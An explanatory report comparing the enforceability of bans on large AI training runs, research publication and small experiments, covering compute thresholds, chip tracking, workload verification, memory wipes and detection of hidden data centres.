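# Enforcing restrictions on AI development: bans on large training runs, publication and small experiments compared

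## What are the three kinds of ban, and what makes a ban enforceable?

Every chatbot or coding assistant is built on a model, a very large set of numbers that computers adjust over weeks or months until it performs well. Companies have made these models far more capable within a few years, and people disagree about how dangerous the next ones will be. Those who are worried fear that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that it could become impossible to control. Some of them want governments to slow AI development or halt it for years.

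A government with that aim could ban large training runs, the publication of research, or the small experiments that test new methods. All three bans are easy to write down, but enforcing them is harder because someone has to notice a breach and be able to act on it. Much of the detailed work on enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that favours a halt. Its staff have a stake in showing that a halt could work, so their estimates of what inspectors can do need to be compared with outside sources, while their admissions about inspectors' limits deserve some extra weight.

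### Compute, algorithms and data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into compute, algorithms and data. Compute is computing power, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Data are the examples from which the model learns.

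Compute is the only physical item on that list. A chip has a location, draws electricity and serves one user at a time. A paper or a data file can be sent anywhere in the world at almost no cost, and copies stay in circulation after its author takes down the original.

The inputs can also substitute for one another. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a MIRI paper, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If a government capped only compute, models would keep improving under the cap, which is the main reason people propose restricting research as well.

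Training produces or changes a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages. In pre-training, a model processes text, images or sound for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines it for particular uses, with less computing. Inference means running a finished model, for instance when somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but people ask so many questions that inference accounts for most AI computing, according to Sastry and colleagues. The same chips can do either job, so a data centre full of them is not in itself evidence of training.

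The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from bigger models alone. A cap on the size of training runs does not limit the compute models use to answer.

### The three bans

A training-run ban prohibits using more than a stated amount of compute to train a model. For example, it would forbid a company from using 20,000 advanced chips for three months to train its next chatbot. The company could still run its current chatbot, and a university group could still train tiny models on one machine. The compute threshold is negotiable. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above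 10^22.

A publication ban prohibits sharing specified AI research, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A team that found a way to train models with half the compute could use the method itself, but it could not post a paper about it or release the code.

A small-experiment ban prohibits specified AI research even when it needs only a few chips. Such a ban, if in force in 2017, would have had to stop work like the Google research that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models. Barnett calculates that training all the models for the transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips of the time. One H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, could do the same amount of computation in about eleven hours.

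Lawmakers could define forbidden research by its size or its purpose. Barnett describes two versions of a size rule, one limiting the operations a researcher may use in a given period, say 10^21 FLOP a month, and the other limiting the hardware a researcher may own, say five H100s. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of one model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so the hardware limit would have blocked it even though the monthly limit on operations would have allowed it.

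A purpose rule restricts experiments according to what they are for. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across scattered sites, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. It expressly permits work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and similar applications. A technical body would then decide which restricted topics may continue under monitoring and which must stop.

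An inspector can apply a size rule by counting, but the rule also covers a great deal of harmless work. A purpose rule spares that work, but somebody has to read the code to apply it. The treaty's wording also depends on whether a method would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut the compute required, which a researcher may not know until the experiment is over. Sastry and colleagues recommend, as one of their privacy safeguards, leaving small-scale computing out of any such controls, which would avoid the problem altogether.

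The draft treaty also bars governments from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, so it combines the publication ban with the small-experiment ban. Separating the two is helpful because doing an experiment leaves different evidence from telling people about it.

### From chips to FLOP

One formula connects the hardware that an inspector can count with the limits that a treaty would set:

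total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives the same rule to companies covered by the EU's AI Act, but splits useful speed into a chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Writers on the subject usually count hardware in H100-equivalents. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 useful operations per second.

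Sixteen H100-equivalents therefore perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, a little over seven days, and 10^24 FLOP in a hundred times as long, about two years. Scher and colleagues obtain the same figures. They chose sixteen chips as the largest cluster to leave unmonitored partly because its owner could reach the monitored range within days but would find the prohibited range impractical. Such a set cost about $500,000 in 2025. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP that year, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of that size would take sixteen chips two centuries.

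The result depends on assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Many developers have used 16-bit numbers for training. At that precision, the same chips run at half the speed, and the two periods become two weeks and four years.

A developer can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. For a common type of language model, the European Commission gives the approximation 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An inspector who had the chip records and the parameter and token counts could check one estimate against the other, although the Commission allows companies a 30 per cent margin of error.

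Regulators must choose which compute to include in the total. The European Commission counts the compute a company uses to generate private training data, including data it later discards. It excludes exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge. If a ban on large training runs used this method, a laboratory could run thousands of experiments in search of a better algorithm, and none of them would count toward the limit for its next model.

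### What makes a ban enforceable

A physical trace is the most useful evidence an inspector can have. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A finished paper leaves no such trace, and an experiment on a handful of chips leaves very little. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, another MIRI paper, knowing of no method that would reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s.

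The number of actors a ban must restrain matters nearly as much. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, and few companies have the computing power to develop the leading models. Scher estimates that plausibly tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI methods. Anyone with an internet connection can share a paper.

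A ban is also harder to enforce when forbidden work looks like permitted work. A data centre that trains an illegal model may look from outside like one that answers customers' questions. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside. For that, the owners would have to monitor and report what their computers do, which raises privacy concerns. Research presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since an improvement meant for reading X-rays may also make a general-purpose model cheaper to train.

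Authorities have time to remedy some breaches. A training run takes weeks or months, and an authority that finds it halfway through can switch off the machines. If the run has already finished, the authority can still seize the weights, provided no copy has left the site. Nobody can recall the weights once a developer has put them on the internet, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says of open-weight models. The result of an experiment is even harder to take back, because the researchers remember it.

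Checking compliance burdens different people under each ban. The operator of a large data centre can admit inspectors and pass the expense on to customers. Researchers under surveillance lose privacy, and Sastry and colleagues note that civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do to control people, as distinct from chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about the location or capacity of computers can reveal other strategic information, so governments may resist checks that they would gladly impose on a rival.

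### Detecting, proving and stopping

The last test is what happens after a violation is detected, which the technical literature covers least. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long MIRI survey of ways to catch covert violations, excludes how to respond to them. Verification means gathering evidence that justifies confidence in another party's compliance, and enforcement adds the penalties or other actions that follow a breach.

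An agency that notices a warehouse drawing 30 megawatts has detected what could be a secret training run or a cryptocurrency mine. To prove a breach, it needs access to the machines, the code or the people who work there. To stop the breach, it needs power over the owner, through a court order and a police force at home or sanctions and threats abroad. Scher and colleagues would have states begin with diplomacy and economic pressure and allow them to escalate until they had disrupted the project.

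Each step can fail on its own. Scher suggests testing new models for capability gains that known methods cannot explain, but treats such a gain only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can yet predict well how capable a training run will make a model. Legal powers may also go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

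Violations of a publication ban are unusually easy to detect and prove, but hard to stop in time. When somebody posts a forbidden paper under their own name, the authorities can find it with a search engine and see on the first page who wrote it, but by then other people have copies.

Even imperfect checking has some value, because the fear of being caught deters violations. Checking also affects whether states agree to a ban in the first place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, because acting alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

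### Who would break a ban

How well a ban works depends on who is trying to evade it. Scher considers three kinds of violator: established companies, states that run secret projects, and independent researchers with few resources.

OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are examples of companies that are very good at building AI and generally obey the law. The authorities know where they are, so inspectors would spend little effort finding them and much more checking what they do, using on-site auditors, records and code reviews. Breaches would probably be borderline, and some would be accidental. Scher expects that a criminal prohibition would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The estimate is informal, and the paper describes it as speculative. Most of the fall would presumably come from companies like these and their investors.

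A state with a secret project is a far more capable opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments spend billions of dollars on AI and might spend billions more on defeating the inspectors. Such a government also controls the police and customs officers who would enforce a ban in its own territory. It does not want to publish its results, so a publication ban would not expose it, although the ban might deprive it of other people's discoveries.

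Independent researchers can't afford a large training run and couldn't hide one. Scher thinks that if they made any progress, it would come slowly through many small contributions, or from an entirely new approach to AI. Some might publish openly out of conviction, which would make them easy to identify. The rest could work on equipment too small to find. Their main handicap is a shortage of skilled people. That shortage would shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, because copying a capable model costs almost nothing and the smaller ones run on consumer hardware.

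## How would a ban on large training runs be checked at known data centres?

An inspector needs a limit to check against, and the published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. The MIRI draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a worldwide pause button for compute, would allow 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues would prohibit only training above 10^27 FLOP, as would Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits on AI. The largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

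| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Monitored above (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that reach the prohibited level in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 120,000 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the formula for total FLOP, assuming each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. To enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would watch a small number of enormous sites. To enforce a limit of 10^24, they would have to inspect any site with a hundred or so chips, which might fill a few racks and draw 150 kilowatts. The RAND-led *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the most detailed study from outside the groups that favour a halt, covers the use of thousands of chips over several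 months, so its conclusions apply much more to the higher limits than to the lowest.

No government yet independently checks how much compute developers use for training. The EU places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it relies on numbers that the companies report themselves, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, graded 20 proposed mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Those graded currently deployable have working prototypes or production systems, but they may not have been tested against a government determined to cheat.

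### Tracking the chips

Inspectors could start with buildings or with chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own verification research recommends starting with chips, because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to secure. A developer may also be able to split one training run across several modest sites, none of which would look large enough to matter.

Auditors would record an identifier for each AI chip at the factory, and a registry would track the chip through every sale and move until it was destroyed. Ansari grades a registry as near-term and counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide, as of 2023, that could make the relevant generations of chips. Ansari grades another method, searching customs data for suspicious flows of chips, as currently deployable.

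A factory registry would not cover the millions of chips already in use, so their owners would have to declare them and inspectors would have to visit and count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this first count as the basis for all later checks, because once inspectors know where the chips are, they only have to make sure the chips stay there.

Checking data centres is easier if the chips are in fewer places. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow. The United States and China would move their chips to audited "white sites", and auditors at chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were open to audit. Nobody has tested that figure.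 The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations that are building the monitoring tools.

Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres, because light covers 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel out and back. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version of this check as near-term.

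Nvidia has a tool of this general kind, Fleet Intelligence, which covers about 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company plans to require location checks from specialised AI cloud firms outside the United States but has given no start date. The same article cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

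The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the reply can also be trusted only while the key stays secret. MIRI warns that current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location. Having inspectors check the chips against a list of serial numbers is slower but does not depend on the key.

### Inspectors and cameras

Physical inspection is the only one of Ansari's verification mechanisms in the top grade. Inspectors enter a data centre, count the chips against the registry and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips between visits. This requires no new technology. But it is labour-intensive, because a visit shows the state of a building on only one day and inspectors have to repeat it at every site.

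Counting the chips proves that they are present, but inspectors would need to see the operator's records to know what the chips are computing. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, in AI Frontiers, argues that they could do this now. It suggests that inspectors inside AI companies sort jobs by the compute they use and audit the biggest. This is a sensible way to look for a large training run, which should be near the top of an honest list of jobs. It works less well if the operator can split the run into jobs that look unrelated or leave it off the list.

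Companies that generally obey the law would probably hand over usable records, and staff who knew of a false entry could report it. A government with a secret programme could falsify the records and choose the staff. It might also refuse to let inspectors in.

The United States and the Soviet Union ran into this difficulty when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections, which could also be used for spying. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, describes the number of inspections each side would accept as a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

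### Reading power and network traffic

Much AI verification research is about giving inspectors evidence without showing them the models. The least intrusive approach is to take measurements from outside the data centre's machines. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data moves between them. Ansari rates both these records and power monitoring as deployable now.

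The UN Scientific Advisory Board goes further and says that states can verify, today or in the near future, how compute is divided between training and inference. The evidence for that is mixed. Ansari reports that software trained on such records identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in that research were not trying to mislead anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the method on disguised workloads. Even with honest operators, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about 50 wrong answers per thousand jobs, and inspectors would have to follow up every job wrongly flagged as illegal training.

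Power readings are cruder still. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average during training. A meter would easily detect that, but climate simulations and financial models can also use chips heavily for weeks. According to Ansari, there are no published estimates of how often a power-based test would misidentify such work as AI training.

Inspectors could also use power readings for the more modest task of checking an operator's declaration. The operator says which program a chip is running, and the inspector compares the current flowing into the chip with an earlier recording of the current for that program. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines this method with complete reference recordings and then with incomplete or corrupted ones. Its open questions include how stable the signal is over time and how often alarms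 occur.

Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification tools, is testing several such measurements against deliberate attack. It has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the instruments and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists targets that include estimating compute from power to within 10 per cent and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. The programme runs for 18 months, and the accuracy of these instruments under attack is largely unknown until its results are published.

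### Rerunning a sample of the work

Stronger evidence comes from repeating some of the computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device called a network tap to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes and stores a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anybody alters the data, while the operator keeps the data.

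Later, an auditor picks a random sample of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed facility. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, then run the declared program on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the recorded outputs. In the version *If you can't trust then verify* describes, the operator's model and its customers' conversations stay inside the facility, and only a signed message leaves, confirming that the exchange was within the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the output.

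The auditor can keep costs down by rerunning only a random sample of jobs. If it reruns one in every thousand, an operator who falsifies 100 jobs has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance. A large training run needs so many operations that, if jobs are small, hiding it would mean falsifying many of them. The auditor would therefore probably detect it, as long as the tap records every job.

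A successful rerun proves that the declared program produced the recorded output, but not that the chips did nothing else in the meantime. The auditor also has to do compute accounting, which means adding up the chip-hours that the declared jobs required and comparing the total with what the site could have supplied. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development short of a shutdown depends on compute accounting, because a developer can do forbidden work on any compute the auditors are not watching.

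Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that intensive auditing could hold the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6 per cent, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. Whether that is accurate enough depends on where the ban sets its limit. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in a month, so a 6 per cent error would leave 1.6 × 10^25 unexplained. That is enough for 15 training runs at a limit of 10^24 operations, but a single run at a limit of 10^27 would take more than five years of such gaps.

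The hardware for taps and reruns is still being developed. The engineering firm Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In *Research Note*, Cankaya lists basic questions that engineers still have to settle for the fastest cables inside a cluster, such as whether a split optical signal needs amplifying. Cankaya also asks whether factories could make enough taps in time. Repeated computations also do not match perfectly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an overview of methods for checking inference, reports that current prototypes have to tolerate a mismatch in about 1 per cent of output, and that a dishonest operator could hide other data within that margin.

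### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical, without examining the computation, by limiting how fast data moves between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. Chips that answer questions mostly receive and send text, which is much less data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow connection to everything outside it.

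*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates how slow that connection could be. It divides the 480 trillion tokens of text a month that Google announced in May 2025 by the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents the company had late that year. If a server rack holds the equivalent of 100 H100s, each rack handles roughly 6,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes, a second. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore leave room for ordinary text. The high-speed cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Sending a full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes two or three seconds over such a cable and would take nearly four months under the cap.

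Removing cables and installing limiters is fairly simple, and the overview judges that governments could do both securely with a year's notice. Ansari grades limits imposed by outside equipment as near-term and limits designed into the chips as speculative. However, the cap would obstruct services that send or receive video, and its effect on training depends on developers continuing to use today's methods. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The overview concludes that limits on communication alone might barely slow training, particularly if a developer had some undeclared chips elsewhere.

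The overview lists three additional measures, any one of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms. Inspectors could account for more than 95 per cent of a site's computation, improve reruns until less than 0.01 per cent of the output could carry hidden data, or wipe the machines' memory every few minutes so that no partly trained model survived. When the overview appeared, nobody had built a prototype that reached any of these levels, although its author later added that some demonstrations were probably months away.

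Memory wiping is the one method for which engineers have published measurements. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that lets an inspector check a wipe without trusting the operator. The machine must fill its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspector supplies. The inspector then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. That is long enough to look up a number but too short to recalculate it, so a machine that returns the right numbers must have stored them and overwritten whatever was there before.

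Amodo Design first tested memory wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the method's speed on a server with H200 chips and, from those measurements, estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, and at that rate filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. A data centre could avoid the longer delay by keeping its disks away from the chips, but each wipe would still take most of an hour.

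### Checks built into the chips

The most precise evidence would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, memory use and power draw. They could show an inspector how much computing each chip had done, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the operator's software can access them. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic rules, where the operator cooperates, but the weakest option against an operator who doesn't.

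Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One spreads thousands of security circuits across the chip, each of which allows a fixed amount of computation and then stops working until it receives a new licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The other design puts a separate processor, in a sealed case, between the chip and the rest of the data centre. It would inspect everything passing in or out, count the operations, and destroy its secret keys if anybody opened the case. Ansari puts both designs in the research-and-development grade, since neither has a working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. A programme that began today would therefore cover most computing in five and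 a half to eight years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment of one version of the sealed processor. It says engineers could probably design and test this version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would avoid the wait for old chips to wear out.

The H100, which is already on sale, can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and can issue a signed statement of what the program was. A developer could use this to prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a particular safety test. But the existing version does not work across many chips at once, and large training runs use thousands. Ansari also notes that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in ordinary processors.

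A chip that checks for a licence can also stop when the licence runs out, so it could enforce a ban as well as monitor compliance. One scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Another, which Ansari grades as speculative, would require several governments to approve each large run before it began. Many states would object to buying chips that a foreign power could disable. The RAND-led report likewise calls for several parties to approve any such action.

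Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are also the least developed. A RAND-led team reaches a similar view in its report, which identifies six largely independent sources of evidence: features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The team could outline a plausible answer to every technical problem it found, but it expects that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The sources that depend on people are ready sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear. Ansari replies that chips that reveal tampering would be enough for inspectors, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals.

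### Inference only, or training within limits

These tools can check compliance with two different rules. Under inference-only verification, the operator of a monitored site proves that its chips only run models from an approved list. Under training verification, the operator proves that its training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes training verification as arguably more technically demanding, although it would let some training continue.

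Answering questions with an approved model is easier to check than training because the model doesn't change. An auditor who has the model file and a recorded question can reproduce the answer with little computing, and anything the auditor can't reproduce is suspicious. Training changes the model at every step, so to reproduce it, the auditor needs the model's exact state at a given moment and all the data used after that.

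Researchers have sketched a way to do this called proof of learning. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and logs the data used between them. An auditor then picks an interval, repeats the training from the copy at its start and checks whether this produces the next copy. Ansari classes the method as research and development. The rerun would also need computers that both sides trust with valuable secrets, and no such facility exists.

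The main reason to start with inference only is therefore to gain time. AI 2040, which sets out Plan A, recommends checking inference first and adding verified training later. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the stronger inference checks would probably delay AI development by at least a year if governments adopted them early enough, and that engineers could use the delay to produce better tools. The estimate is based on about a week's work, and it doesn't hold if AI systems can by then invent new training methods quickly.

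In December 2026, Lui cautioned against staking all or most of the technical and political effort on this approach, though she does not think that it is useless or that researchers should turn to training verification at once. One reason for caution is that an inference-only rule is much stricter than any of the proposals in the table. Even the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues allows some training under monitoring. If inspectors could verify only inference, a hospital group that wanted to train a large diagnostic model at a monitored site could not show that it was obeying the law, and governments would have to forbid the work or trust the group without checking.

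Inference may also be more harmful than the rule assumes. A company can use an approved model to write code and plan experiments for its successor, and on the chips this looks the same as serving a customer. The draft treaty commentary in *Article VII*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book by two MIRI leaders, acknowledges that nobody knows how hard it would be to monitor what models are used for. It described as somewhat reassuring that the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance the most dangerous research by much, but expected monitoring to become harder as they improved. AI Frontiers proposes having inspectors monitor the compute that companies use for internal inference and limiting how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Both measures depend on knowing who is using a model and why, which inspectors cannot learn from a rerun.

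### Switching the chips off

If governments agreed on a ban before these tools were ready, they could still turn the machines off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean doing this, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. David is not an expert, but the conclusion fits Ansari's grades. Power meters and physical inspection are usable now, and they are much better at showing that a building is idle than at showing what a busy one is doing. Inspectors would disconnect the chips, seal the racks, and leave cameras to record anyone who broke the seals.

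Shutting down a site with 20,000 H100s would idle more than $600 million of equipment, at the price Scher and colleagues give for a set of sixteen chips. Since most AI computing is inference, the shutdown would mainly stop permitted work, such as answering customers' questions.

Governments could power off only the largest clusters, disconnect the fast cables in the rest, and let those keep serving customers under inspection. This would preserve many services, but it would rely on the communication limits, which may barely slow a determined developer. David (in Somerville) thinks better verification tools would be valuable mainly because they would let data centres switch back on after a pause has begun, which would make governments more willing to agree to a pause.

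## How small a hidden data centre can be found?

Inspectors can only seal racks and read meters at sites they know about. A developer trying to break a training-run ban would do better to use undeclared chips, so the ban also depends on how small a secret data centre searchers can find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that if nobody is trying to hide the sites, searchers can mostly find those down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that has called for an international AI treaty, although much of their paper is about where such a treaty would fail.

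### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement's controls must cover any set of chips large enough to break it. Inspectors must therefore stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing undeclared chips. The paper examines how much harder each of these tasks becomes as a forbidden training run needs fewer chips.

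Policing monitored sites becomes more expensive because there are more of them, but the task stays much the same. Inspectors check each chip individually and can cut the power if they are still in doubt. New chips are also manageable, because the supply chain has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Secret chip factories might become practical if much simpler chips were enough for a dangerous model, but such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

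Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and because there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. If governments can track every new chip, they only have to find the hidden sites once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach them afterwards. But any site that the first search misses can keep running until its chips wear out.

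Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they deal mainly with policing known sites. Two of the eight, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, contain no method for finding hidden sites.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the clearest outward sign of a data centre. Ten thousand H100-equivalents give off about 10 megawatts of heat, which takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove. These make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building itself may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building this small is unusual enough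 for an analyst to notice.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers. Manufacturers' designs for one-megawatt data centres use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad outside, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and releases its heat through outdoor units like those of ordinary air conditioning. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of this kind, so the container has no outward sign of being a data centre.

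Better cameras help only a little. Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimetres across, but they still capture only the exterior, and they need access to the airspace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips never stop running. Commercial satellites can already take such images. In January 2026 the company SatVu released one of a site in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, showing heat from cooling systems and transformers (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The site was a bitcoin mine, which also runs its machines day and night, so an inspector could not have told from the heat alone whether anyone was training AI there.

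Electricity records could narrow the search, because most businesses use much less power at night while a data centre's demand hardly changes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though this probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Even so, investigators could plausibly check every customer on a list this long.

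At one megawatt, the list would contain between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres, along with large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. A 100-kilowatt data centre could go unnoticed among the millions of commercial electricity customers in the United States alone, because many ordinary businesses use at least as much power.

### How good is the evidence?

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one experiment by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

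Four sites are too few to set a precise limit. Since the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program might begin to fail anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that searchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have capabilities not shown in open research.

Finding every large site in a sample is also easier than searching a country, where the program would have to reject millions of other buildings. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Someone would have to look inside those buildings, so images are most useful where a treaty also lets inspectors visit suspect sites, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends.

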